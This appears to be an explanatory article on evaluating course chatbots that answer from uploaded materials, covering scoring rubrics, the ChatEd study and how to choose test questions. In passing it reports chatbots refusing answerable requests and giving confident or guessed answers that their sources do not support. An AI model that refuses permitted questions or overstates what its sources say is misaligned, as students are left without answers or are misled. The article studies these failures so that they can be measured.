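# Evaluating course chatbots that answer from uploaded materials: factual correctness, admitted limits and source citation

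## How a course chatbot answers, and what is asked of the answer

A course chatbot is a program that answers students' questions from documents an instructor has uploaded for one course, such as the syllabus, lecture slides or a textbook. A student types a question in ordinary language and gets a short written reply, often with links to the pages it draws on. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) mentions examples at the University of Michigan and the University of California, Irvine. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Deakin University in Australia piloted in a class of 200 students in late 2023. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects 217 chatbots that college educators built themselves by writing plain-language instructions. Of the 35 that reached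 real users, 32 had at least one reference file attached.

Students ask course chatbots many routine questions. In *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (Lian, 2025), students in a fluid mechanics class often asked the chatbot about exam schedules, homework deadlines and class policies, all of which were already in the syllabus.

Evaluators look for three properties in the answers. Are they correct by the course materials? When the materials hold no answer, does the chatbot admit it? And do the sources it cites support what it has written? (An early system, which Wang, Ramos and Lawrence (2024), in *ChatEd*, present, had much the same three requirements.)

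The examples below come from an invented databases course. Under its syllabus, late work loses 10% of the mark per day, for at most three days, and the exam is closed-book. An old slide deck still in the chatbot's files lists the exam as open-book. No document gives the exam room.

### One question, from upload to reply

Suppose a student in this course asks, "My assignment is two days late. How much do I lose?" The answer is 20% of the mark. Chatbots usually find it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), which writes the answer from them.

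Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text from each uploaded file and cuts it into passages short enough to store and retrieve as single units. Lian's system limits each passage to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), and Lian found that keeping the section heading inside each passage improved retrieval. Syllabot, the system in *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), cuts the syllabuses of 97 courses at their headings and stores each passage with a path such as "Microeconomics I > Course Objectives". Barnett and colleagues point out that very short passages make some questions unanswerable and very long ones bring in noise. A cut in the middle of the late-work rule would leave "10% per day" in one passage and "at most three days" in the next.

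To index the passages, a program called an embedding model then converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Beacon, the chatbot described in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (Gray and Hobbs, 2026), stores these lists along with a record of each passage's origin, down to the slide number. It needs this record to cite its sources.

When the student's question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest lists. The common measure is cosine similarity:

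similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and p is a passage's. You get the product q · p by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |q| is the length of q drawn as an arrow. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and the score falls as their directions diverge. With made-up lists of two numbers, a question at (1, 2) scores 0.99 against a late-work passage at (2, 3) and 0.45 against a passage on table joins at (3, 0). Lian's real lists have 512 numbers. Because this kind of search can overlook exact terms, Lian also runs a keyword search, and a second model re-ranks the merged results.

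A follow-up question such as "Can you explain more?" does not resemble any text in a syllabus, so Beacon first uses the earlier conversation to rewrite it as a self-contained query.

The chatbot then passes the few closest passages to the language model. Beacon passes on the top seven, however poor the match. Farinas and colleagues, whose JAMN Bot answers questions about deferring exams, set a minimum similarity of 0.3, but the lowest score they observed was 0.505, so every question retrieved six passages. A search like this always returns something. If a student asks the databases chatbot for the exam room, the model will receive half a dozen passages, some about the exam but none giving the room. Whether the student learns that this information is missing depends on what the model does with the passages.

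The prompt, the written instructions that accompany the passages, sets out what the model should do. Beacon's prompt restricts the model to the retrieved teaching materials and forbids speculation where the evidence is thin. Its replies include references to the original slides or handouts where relevant. Under Lian's looser prompt, the model should politely refuse questions outside its knowledge, but the prompt doesn't specify whether that knowledge includes facts from the model's own training. A model can fail to follow either prompt. If all goes well, the student reads, "You lose 20% of the mark (Syllabus, Late work)."

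### Four terms

An answer is **correct** if it agrees with the reference answer, which course staff wrote or accepted in advance. "You lose 20%" is correct for the assignment that is two days late.

An answer is **grounded** (many papers say "faithful") if the passages the chatbot received support it, whether or not those passages are right. For example, if the search returns an old slide deck that says the exam is open-book, but the rule has since changed, a chatbot that repeats the old rule gives a grounded but wrong answer.

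Measuring grounding alone can miss errors, because a chatbot's answers can be fully grounded and still be incorrect. Farinas and colleagues had three people rate JAMN Bot's answers from 0 to 2 for both grounding and correctness. On ten questions about the exam-deferral policy, the answers averaged 2.0 for grounding but only 1.367 for correctness.

A question is **unanswerable** if its answer is not in the course materials. For example, "Which room is the exam in?" is unanswerable if the materials don't give the room, even though the instructor knows it.

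An **abstention** is a reply that reports this gap instead of answering: "The course materials do not give the exam room. Please ask your instructor." Abstaining on the late-work question would be a mistake, since the syllabus covers it. When Liu and colleagues label conversations, they separate such needless refusals from incorrect content and grounding failures, which is useful because each problem needs a different fix.

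### What can go wrong, and what it damages

| Step | Failure | In the databases course | Property damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | A document is missing | The chatbot makes up an exam room | Admitting the gap |
| Upload | An outdated document remains | The chatbot takes "open-book" from the old slides | Correctness; the citation still supports the answer |
| Extraction | A table comes out scrambled | The syllabus shows the penalty as a table, and 30% lands beside "two days" | Correctness |
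| Retrieval | The wrong passages come back | The chatbot reports that the materials give no late penalty | Admitting gaps, since this gap is false; correctness, if the chatbot guesses instead |
| Writing | The model misreads the right passage | "You lose 10%" for two days | Correctness and citation support |
| Writing | The model adds outside knowledge | "You lose 20%, unless you have a doctor's note" | Citation support; correctness too, if the course has no such exception |
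| Citing | The citation points to the wrong passage | "You lose 20%", with a link to a slide on the exam | Citation support |

When the uploaded materials do not answer a question, the chatbot should say so. According to Barnett and colleagues, it may answer anyway if the question is related to the materials. The question about the exam room is an example.

Extraction failures are harder to see. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that converts page images to text, describes a value that slips under the wrong column header, so that the table still looks well formed but the answer is wrong. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, show a contract in which someone had struck out "ninety (90)" and left "sixty (60) days" as the deadline. The extraction software copied every character but dropped the strikethrough, so the language model received both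 numbers as if neither had been deleted. Across documents where formatting carried meaning in this way, the extracted text scored 82.9% for accuracy, while the answers based on it scored 52.8%. For tables that ran across two pages, answer accuracy with one of the strongest extraction tools was 22 percentage points lower than with perfect text.

These documents were deliberately difficult, and a syllabus exported straight from a word processor should cause fewer errors. But instructors do revise syllabuses by striking things out. A scrambled passage also makes citations harder to check, because the version in the chatbot's database supports the wrong answer while the original page contradicts it.

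Retrieval fails too often to be taken for granted. Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, tested standard search by meaning on 195 real student questions and found that it did not reliably retrieve the content the teaching required. JAMN Bot's retriever ranked a passage containing the answer first for two thirds of 36 answerable questions, but for 11% of them, none of the six passages it returned contained the answer. That miss rate is worse than it sounds because the collection held only ten passages, and six drawn at random would have included one with the answer 73% of the time.

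A stricter cut-off can also make a chatbot miss evidence that is in its materials. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a chatbot that rejects passages below a set relevance score. In a test of 400 conversational turns across five courses, 93 turns ended with no qualifying passage. Some of those refusals were intended, but 66 were other requests, spread over 24 topics. For 19 of those topics, a cleaner phrasing retrieved evidence that was already in the collection. A refusal looks the same to the student whether or not the evidence is there, and only someone who knows the documents can tell the difference.

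Even when given the right passage, the model may misstate it. Shapiro and Lindemann gave one candidate model fixed, relevant evidence on why firms hold cash, and it presented a qualified benefit as guaranteed. The answer had passed an automatic check that its quotations matched the source word for word. Similarly, the model in the databases course could quote "10% per day" exactly and then get the total wrong.

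Answering from outside knowledge is less clearly a failure, because some designers want it. The assistant in *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) uses the model's general knowledge whenever a question does not match the course content. Lian gives instructors a setting from 0, which confines the model to the uploaded material, to 100, which lets it draw freely on outside knowledge. This may do no harm when a student asks what a foreign key is, but a student who asks about the late penalty is told what other courses do.

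*An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) argues that citations let students trace an answer back to the course material. In an audit of ten CourseChat requests, every citation led to a real passage, but only three replies had proper support. Four missed evidence that was available, two contradicted their source and one was partly grounded. Shapiro and Lindemann picked the requests to diagnose faults, so the proportions are a poor guide to what students typically encounter, but the audit shows that a working link is not an adequate test of citation support.

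Liu and colleagues found incorrect content in 10.1% of 900 conversations with real users, which gives a rough idea of its frequency in ordinary use. In 53.8% of the conversations, the chatbots skipped steps the teacher had asked for. Many of those chatbots were tutors or writing aids with a set procedure to follow, and checking answers for factual correctness, admitted limits and source citation would not detect the skipped steps.

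### Why the three belong together

An instructor who reads a wrong answer about her own course will usually spot it. The student asked because he did not know.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how a chatbot's errors affect learners. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its replies. The 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine, a button under each reply for reporting problems, and a small bonus for using it. According to the university's own account, Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who met errors got 25 to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in the group that met none. Some participants had checked a reply only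 when it contradicted what they already believed, which does little to protect a beginner.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students notice invented references, which anyone can look up, but miss flawed reasoning, which takes knowledge of the subject to detect. A general warning on the page probably does not solve this problem. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) expresses doubt that its disclaimer worked, since students may lack the time or ability to verify every reply. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, roughly as one would expect when a warning doesn't indicate which answers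 to doubt.

Students need the chatbot to answer correctly or, when the materials don't cover a question, to warn them about that particular question. No chatbot does both every time, so students also need to know where to check the answer. The citation is probably the weakest of these protections, because few of Li's participants caught errors with a textbook open beside them, although a link to the exact passage is easier to check than a whole book.

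A bad chatbot can also score well if only one property is measured. For example, a chatbot that abstained on every question would handle the exam room question perfectly but be useless for everything else. If it instead took "open-book" from the old slides and linked to them, it would earn full marks for citation support, but even a careful student who followed the link would find the wrong answer confirmed.

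## Scoring rubrics, from ChatEd's fifteen criteria to separate scales

Before anyone can score the three properties, the graders need a rubric: written criteria and a scale. The simplest rubric gives each answer a single label. Sajja, Sermet and colleagues (2023), in *Platform-Independent and Curriculum-Oriented Intelligent Assistant for Higher Education*, asked an assistant called VirtualTA 70 questions about each of 38 syllabuses and marked every reply true, partial or false. They counted 95.3% of the replies as correct, or 96.5% with the partial ones. (VirtualTA was working from syllabus facts that the researchers had already corrected by hand. In an earlier round without those corrections, the figure was 76.5%.)

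The researchers preferred "Answer not found" to a wrong answer but had no separate label for it. When a syllabus listed no teaching assistant, VirtualTA sometimes gave the instructor's office hours instead. The researchers marked this false, as they did when it gave the course number as the course name. The percentage therefore doesn't distinguish failing to admit that information is missing from misreading the syllabus.

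### The ChatEd test

The evaluation of ChatEd, by Wang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, dates from December 2023 and used a much fuller rubric. It had fifteen criteria under three headings:

| Relevance | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | **Factual correctness** | Clarity |
| Conciseness | **Acknowledgment of limitations** | Empathy and tone |
| Contextual awareness | Logical consistency | Follow-up |
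| Detail tailoring | Completeness | Error correction |
| Topic alignment | Information source | **Source citation** |

All three properties appear among the criteria, in bold. Factual correctness means that answers agree with the uploaded documents, and acknowledgment of limitations means that the chatbot is open about what it doesn't know or can't do. Both count towards accuracy. Source citation counts towards helpfulness, as does a friendly tone.

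The 60 test questions came from students in two database courses, who had asked them in office hours or by email during an earlier study. Some were general ("Can each table have multiple foreign keys?"), some depended on the course's own vocabulary, and some were administrative ("Is the exam open-book?"). The researchers added an expected answer to each from the lecture content, then put 20 of the questions to ChatEd and to ChatGPT 3.5, which had no course documents. The instructor and teaching assistants scored each reply from 1 to 5 under each of the three headings.

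ChatEd averaged 5 for relevance, 5 for accuracy and 4.5 for helpfulness. ChatGPT averaged 4.4, 4.4 and 3.4.

Much of this design was sound. It used real questions, which are messier than the ones researchers invent, and the graders knew what the course taught. It also covered factual correctness, admitted limits and source citation, which few later rubrics for course chatbots do. The problem was how it combined the scores.

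### What three averages leave out

Each score covers five criteria, so neither admitting limits nor citing sources has its own result. ChatEd's 4.5 for helpfulness means it lost about 10 points over 20 replies, but it could have lost them for missing sources, unclear wording or a cold tone.

Wang and colleagues print the grades for five questions, which show how much the graders had to improvise. Asked when the midterm exams were, ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the course schedule and suggested checking the syllabus. This reply got 5 for relevance, 5 for accuracy and 1 for helpfulness. Asked for the major components of the course, ChatGPT apologised and asked which course the student meant. That reply got 1 on all three. Only the first reply says outright that ChatGPT lacks access, but both make clear that it is missing information, and nothing in the rubric explains a four-point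 difference in accuracy.

The helpfulness scores were also a poor measure of citation. ChatGPT got 5 for helpfulness on a question about drawing a database diagram, though the part of its reply printed in the paper cites no source. A strict grader would still have checked only whether a reply listed sources, so the lists of page numbers at the end of ChatEd's replies would satisfy the criterion even if the pages were wrong.

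Some criteria don't apply to every reply. Contextual awareness and follow-up both concern earlier turns in a conversation, so they don't apply when a student asks a single question. Error correction matters only if the student's question contains an error. A "yes" also counts in a reply's favour under factual correctness but against it under information source, where the grader checks for material from outside the documents. Two careful graders could easily give a reply different scores even if they agree about the reply itself.

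An average of 5 out of 5 means that virtually every reply got the top mark, so an improved ChatEd could not have scored higher. The margin of error on 20 answers is another problem. Replies with visible faults also got the top mark. Asked whether "chunk" and "block" are interchangeable, ChatEd answered "No" and then added that the documents do not specifically define "chunk". This reply got 5 on all three scores. It may well have been right, but if the documents leave one of the terms undefined, they don't give enough support for a flat "No".

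A separate test of whole conversations has a clearer case. One sample conversation began with "What are transactions?" When the student later asked ChatEd to explain the first question further, it explained indexes. The graders gave that conversation 5 for accuracy. The explanation was presumably true, but the student had asked about transactions.

Scores bunched at the top also make it hard to measure how well graders agree. *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) describes seven people who rated texts on a six-point scale. Most of the raters gave texts by native writers almost only 5s and 6s. The raters substantially agreed, but the intraclass correlation, a standard agreement statistic, was 0.14, where 1 is perfect. That statistic depends on differences between the texts, and the scores for these texts barely differed.

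The comparison with ChatGPT is fair for a student choosing between the two tools, but it is little evidence of how well ChatEd searches documents or uses what it finds. ChatGPT's average of 4.4 for accuracy means it lost about 12 points over 20 replies. If the five printed examples were among those 20, two of them account for 8 of the 12 points. One of the two is the question about the components of a course whose documents ChatGPT had never received. A better control would have been ChatGPT with the syllabus pasted into the conversation.

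Finally, completeness and acknowledgment of limitations share the accuracy score, though they can conflict. In the invented databases course, a chatbot that says it doesn't know the exam room deserves full marks for admitting the gap, but it leaves the student's only question unanswered. A grader who weighs the two equally might give it a 3, while a made-up room number would look complete. Automated scoring can also penalize abstention. *ragR* (2026), on software for evaluating RAG systems, describes a relevance measure that gives "I don't know based on the provided context" a zero.

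### One score or several

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide a judgment. A holistic rubric produces one overall score, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric breaks those qualities down into yes/no checks. ChatEd's rubric was partly analytic and partly holistic, because it scored three headings separately but gave each a single overall score.

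Separate scores show what to fix. They also help with the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one quality affects the scores for the others. For example, a fluent, friendly reply can look more accurate than it is. For this reason, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with language models, has the model judge each criterion in a separate request. A human grader can do something similar by scoring every reply for correctness before starting on citations.

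The scores have to stay separate in the results as well. Nicoletti and Ciancarini (2026), in *Essence Coach*, had three experts rate replies about a software engineering framework from 1 to 3 for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The experts didn't know which model had written which reply. Adding document search raised the average for every model, in one case from 2.0 to 2.7, and the paper credits better factual accuracy. But it publishes only the combined averages, so the gain could equally have come from completeness. (In the MacEwan study of JAMN Bot, likewise, a combined 1.436 out of 2 conceals Farinas and colleagues' separate scores of 1.632 for grounding and 1.240 for correctness.)

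A rubric can have several scores and still omit important ones. In *EduMod-LLM* (2025), two experienced teaching assistants scored 180 replies to data science students for factuality, relevance and style. *From Domain Understanding to Design Readiness* (2026) uses five dimensions for a software engineering tutor: accuracy, relevance and three aspects of teaching manner. Neither rubric has a score for admitted limits or for citations. Nicoletti and Ciancarini's rubric also lacks both, although they deliberately wrote some questions that had no clear answer in the documents.

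### Yes/no checks or a graded scale

A yes/no check is quick to apply and leaves graders less room to use their own standards, but it handles partly right answers poorly. If the chatbot gives the daily late penalty but leaves out the three-day limit, neither "yes" nor "no" describes the reply well.

More levels allow finer distinctions only while graders can tell neighbouring levels apart. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to define each of five levels. The team found that even experts would struggle to place a response on some criteria, and switched to yes/no. Rao and Callison-Burch had a language model grade 100 invented chatbot conversations and compared its grades with reference labels. On the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, it matched 87% of the labels. On four graded criteria it matched only 38 to 58%, but it was within one level 85 to 93% of the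 time. A grader with two options will match more often by chance, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the formats on this evidence. Still, the results suggest that the difference between a 3 and a 4 may carry little information.

A rubric's format may matter less than what its checks require. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, planted flaws in security reports and had language models grade them under different rubrics. With six checks written by hand, the models passed 96 to 98% of the flawless reports, whether the checks appeared as a yes/no list, one paragraph or a set of 1–5 scales. With twelve checks written by another model, they passed 4 to 8% in the same three formats. Many of those checks required things nobody had asked the reports to contain, such as advice on fixing the problem. For a course chatbot, a reasonable-sounding check that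 every reply gives an example would fail replies that don't need one, such as "You lose 20% of the mark."

Format did matter in one of their tests, which used summaries and answers written from source texts. Applying ten general checks one by one, the grading model passed 41% of the responses that human annotators had judged faithful, compared with 75% when it read the checks as a single paragraph. Several checks forbade the light inference needed to combine two passages into one answer. Course chatbots constantly combine passages this way, so a citation check should allow that inference.

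### Words for each level

Each score needs a description, or graders will decide for themselves what it means. But descriptions can be too vague to help. In a prompt for scoring correctness, *RAGalyst* (2025) gives 0.3 to an answer with "minor relevance" and 0.5 to one with "moderate relevance" that contains inaccuracies. A grader has to decide where minor ends and moderate begins. A specific description, such as "gives the daily rate but not the total", leaves the grader much less to decide.

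*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) offers some evidence that definitions change scores. Language models placed political actors on a 21-point scale, first with only the two ends named and then with full definitions. With full definitions, their scores moved by 1.79 points on average, and the models agreed with one another more. One model moved the Israeli party Likud from +4 to −3 on liberal democracy once the definition specified that how power is exercised counted as well as holding elections. Greater agreement doesn't show that the new scores are better, since a bad definition can also pull all the raters towards the same wrong number. Instructors therefore have good reason to try out their descriptions on a few real replies first.

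Some replies fit no level. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) labels replies as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The last label keeps a refusal from counting as an error. Rao and Callison-Burch also let the grader answer "cannot assess", and the evaluator then chooses whether to skip that criterion or count it as zero, partial credit or a failure. This choice can change the result considerably, so it belongs in the rubric from the start.

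### When one error should sink the answer

Adding up scores lets a response's strengths compensate for its weaknesses. This is fine for tone and length, but much less sensible when a polite, well-cited reply gives a student the wrong rule for an exam. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) separates hard rules, which make a response unacceptable if it breaks them, from principles, which a response can satisfy to a degree. A course chatbot's rubric should include a hard rule against contradicting current course rules.

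Penalties can do the same job. In simplified form, Rao and Callison-Burch's formula is

score = (points earned − penalties) / maximum points

with anything below 0 counted as 0. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points, a supporting citation 1, and the right decision about whether to answer 1. A wrong answer with a supporting citation earns 2 of the 4 points, or 50%. With a 2-point penalty for contradicting a course rule, it scores 0.

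*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies this idea to a whole test. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4. Say one chatbot gets 16 of 20 questions right and 4 wrong, while another gets 12 right and abstains on 8. The first has the higher plain accuracy, 80% to 60%. With the penalty, the first scores 16 − 16 = 0 and the second scores 12. The penalty of 4 reflects a judgment about harm, and an instructor may prefer 2. Using plain accuracy also involves a judgment about harm, because it treats a wrong answer as no more harmful than an abstention.

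A rubric should have few checks that an answer must pass, because graders make mistakes. Asgari and colleagues calculate that if each check wrongly fails 5% of good answers, only about 60% of good answers will pass all ten checks (0.95^10). With fifteen checks, as many as ChatEd had criteria, it would be 46%. In their experiment, allowing a single "No" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, using the same individual verdicts.

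### A rubric with three scales

Each scale in the rubric below has three levels, each described by something a grader can check against the reference answer or the cited passage. A dash means the scale doesn't apply.

| Score | Correctness | Limits | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agrees with the reference answer on everything the student asked | Answers a question that the materials cover, or says plainly that they don't cover it | Cited passages support every factual statement |
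| 1 | Agrees as far as it goes, but leaves out part of what the student asked | Says, rightly, that the materials give no answer, then guesses one | Cited passages support the main statement but not all the others |
| 0 | Contradicts the reference answer or a current course rule | Answers an unanswerable question as if the materials covered it, or says they lack an answer they contain | No citation, or the cited passages don't support the main statement |
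| — | The question is unanswerable, or the chatbot abstained | (Always applies) | The reply states no facts that need a source |

The middle level of the limits scale covers replies that decline to answer and then answer anyway, which a yes/no check would miss. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, has a separate "hedge" category based on earlier work on such replies. The citation scale requires graders to read the cited passage, not just test the link.

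Here are three replies from the databases course, with their scores.

| Question | Reply | Correctness | Limits | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the exam open-book? | "Yes, the exam is open-book (Slides, Week 1)." | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Which room is the exam in? | "The course materials do not give the exam room, but it will probably be the usual lecture hall." | — | 1 | 0 |
| My assignment is two days late. How much do I lose? | "You lose 10% of the mark per day (Syllabus, Late work)." | 1 | 2 | 2 |

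The open-book reply repeats the old slides, so it scores 2 for citation and 0 for correctness. It scores 2 for limits because the materials cover the question and the chatbot was right to answer. Under ChatEd's criterion, a grader could have passed this reply because the old slides were among the documents provided. Grading against a reference answer removes that ambiguity.

The first half of the reply about the room is a proper abstention and would have earned 2 for limits and a dash for citation on its own. The guess makes both scores worse. Correctness gets a dash even if the exam is in the lecture hall, because the materials contain nothing to check the guess against.

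The late-work reply is true, but it doesn't give the total the student asked for, so the student has to work it out. Some graders would call that correct, but it scores 1 under this rubric because the level 1 description covers replies that leave out part of what the student asked.

Simple totals would give the open-book reply 4 points out of 6, the room reply 1 out of 4 and the late-work reply 5 out of 6. The open-book reply could send a student into a closed-book exam unprepared, yet it would score 67%, well above the 25% for a clumsy guess about a room. A cap corrects this by failing any reply with 0 for correctness or limits, whatever its other scores. A 0 for citation shouldn't trigger the cap, because the answer may still be right. Under this rule only the open-book reply fails.

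An evaluation should report each scale's average separately, along with the number of replies scored. Here the averages are 0.5 for correctness (two replies), 1.67 for limits (three) and 1.33 for citation (three). The counts matter because a chatbot could raise its correctness average by refusing to answer hard questions. Each of those refusals would get a dash for correctness and a 0 for limits, so an instructor who sees correctness rise while limits fall knows to check for such refusals.

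## Choosing test questions and writing reference answers

An evaluation needs test questions and reference answers to check the chatbot's replies against. The questions can come from the course forum, office hours, the chatbot's logs, the course staff, or a language model that generates them from the uploaded materials.

### Where to find questions

Forum posts are real student questions, and staff have usually answered them already. Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, collected 2,738 question-answer pairs from a calculus forum in Lausanne, and the instructor picked 150 representative ones for testing. They had first removed posts with little content, including those about lecture logistics. Leaving out logistics may suit a calculus assistant, but a course chatbot gets many such questions and may handle them badly. Shen, Ai and colleagues (2026),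 in *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students*, tested a tutor on 91 forum posts from a data science course. It answered 81% of logistics posts correctly, and 98 to 100% of the other types. Many of the errors occurred where the materials gave no clear guidance and the tutor assumed an answer.

Forum posts need cleaning before they can be used as test questions. Shen and colleagues started with 620 posts and dropped 238 because they contained images. About 35% of the questions concerned a particular project, quiz or exam question, often giving only its number ("P2 Q10"). Replies within a thread make little sense alone, so *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), a study of virtual teaching assistants, used only posts that opened a thread. Privacy rules also kept the study's posts from being published, even without names.

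The 60 questions that Wang and colleagues used for ChatEd came from office hours and email. These sources may include questions that students would rather not post in public, but someone has to write them down at the time.

Questions from chatbot logs come closest to what students will ask the chatbot. Brisson and colleagues logged their 195 questions over three weeks from 24 students who had consented. But logs don't exist before launch, and they miss students who gave up on the chatbot. They also contain repeats. *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026) reports that removing duplicates and filtering reduced 1,340 logged questions to 1,046. When evaluators remove duplicates, they should keep a count for each question to show how often students ask it.

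A survey can supply test questions before the chatbot launches. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) asked students at a Warsaw faculty what they had recently needed to know about their studies. They got 322 questions from 89 people and suggest that 50 to 100 are enough to be useful.

Staff can write important questions that students rarely ask, or balance the set across kinds of request. The instructor in Brisson's study wrote 96 questions to cover five kinds evenly. But staff tend to write the questions they would like students to ask. The test set in *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025) has 29 questions from assignments and 21 theoretical questions suited to an oral exam, so it can't show how a chatbot answers questions about deadlines.

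Generated questions take almost no effort to produce, and each comes with the passage that answers it. Kucia and Gawlik generated 1,851 questions from the same faculty's documents. These were spread over 165 sources, while the students' questions drew on 53. The generator produced no questions in the academic calendar category, although the calendar was the source for a quarter of the student questions that had a source.

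### Borrowed wording

People who write a question with the passage in front of them tend to reuse its words. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) points this out in SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Language models have the same habit. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) found it in earlier question generators, using a simple measure:

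overlap = words in the question that also appear in the passage / words in the question

Suppose the syllabus in the invented databases course reads, "Late work loses 10% of the mark per day, for at most three days." A model might generate the question "How much of the mark per day does late work lose?" Seven of its 11 words are in the passage, an overlap of 0.64. A student might type "handed in 2 days late what happens", which shares only two of its seven words with the passage, "days" and "late" (0.29). A search that finds the passage for the first question may well miss it for the second.

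Keyword search benefits more than other methods when a question shares words with the passage that answers it. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), search by meaning beat keyword search on four of five question sets, all except SQuAD. The tests of Syllabot in *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* show the effect more directly because they deliberately varied the wording. Keyword search found the right passages about as often as the other methods when questions kept the passage's words, but clearly less often when questions paraphrased the passage.

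Kucia and Gawlik measured how often the right source appeared among the top five results. It appeared for 82 to 90% of generated questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53 to 55% of students' questions. Returning the same five most requested pages every time would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions. Borrowed wording probably explains only part of the gap. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, against 15.7 for the generated ones, and some were as vague as "Timetable?" People may also write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

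Generated questions can also make retrieval look worse than it is. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the Danish National Encyclopedia, whose users mostly type the name of a topic. A combined keyword and meaning search returned sources for 72.2% of these real queries, and the other 27.8% needed a language model's help with the search. Judging by the generated questions, over 90% of queries would have needed that help, because these questions were longer and used a broader vocabulary that matched the articles less well.

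Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found that systems consistently scored lower on human questions than on generated ones. Rankings of retrieval settings, such as the number of passages, were similar on both, but rankings of language models often differed. An instructor could therefore use generated questions to choose how many passages to retrieve, but shouldn't rely on them to choose the model. Even the retrieval choice is worth checking on real questions. In Warsaw, a combined search beat search by meaning on the generated set, 90% to 85%, but took 1.7 times as long. On the 165 student questions that could be scored, the two were effectively tied, with the combined search finding three fewer sources.

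A filter can remove much of the borrowed wording. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, rejected any generated question that shared four consecutive words with its passage or scored above 0.35 on a standard measure of text overlap. A model then paraphrased the remaining questions, and each paraphrase had to pass the same filter. The late-work question would have failed because it copies "of the mark per". Keyword search ranked the right passage first for only 36.3% of the final 951 questions.

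### Sampling by type and reweighting

A random sample of real questions contains few of the rarer types. If 5% of questions need several documents, a sample of 80 will include about four, too few to judge how well the chatbot answers them. Shen and colleagues sorted their posts into logistics, concepts, software setup and programming, then took from each group the most viewed 15% and a random 10% of the rest.

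Another option is to test equal numbers of each type and correct for the real mix afterwards:

overall score = sum of (share of real questions × score) over all types

Here are made-up results for the databases chatbot, with 20 questions of each type. A question that needs several documents counts only under that type.

| Type | Correct | Share of real questions | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|
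| Administrative | 18 of 20 (90%) | 60% | 54.0% |
| Conceptual | 17 of 20 (85%) | 15% | 12.75% |
| Assignment help | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20% | 14.0% |
| Several documents | 7 of 20 (35%) | 5% | 1.75% |
| **Overall** | **56 of 80 (70%)** | **100%** | **82.5%** |

The chatbot got 70% of the test questions right, but it would get about 82.5% right with the real mix of questions. That mix also changes during a course. If assignment help rose to 50% of questions in a deadline week, with 25% administrative, 15% conceptual and 10% needing several documents, the same accuracy on each type of question would give 74% overall.

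Reweighting makes some answers count for much more than others. One administrative answer now moves the overall score by 3 points (60% / 20), while one that needs several documents moves it by a quarter of a point, so it makes sense to test more questions of the common types. The results should still include the scores by type, because for a student whose question needs several documents, the relevant score is 35%, not the overall 82.5%.

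### Six kinds of answerability

A test set also needs questions that the materials don't fully answer. Of the 322 student questions in Warsaw, 49% had no single page that answered them. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too ambiguous to match to a page. The databases course gives an example of each main kind:

| Kind | Question | What a good reply says |
|---|---|---|
| Fully answerable | My assignment is two days late. How much do I lose? | 20% of the mark |
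| Partly answerable | Is the exam closed-book, and which room is it in? | It is closed-book; the materials don't give the room |
| Absent but close to something present | Which room is the exam in? | The materials don't give the room |
| Outside the course | How do I get a parking permit? | The course materials don't cover this |
| False premise | Why does late work lose half the mark on the first day? | It doesn't; it loses 10% per day |
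| Answered differently by two documents | Is the exam open-book? | No; the current syllabus says closed-book and replaces the old slides |

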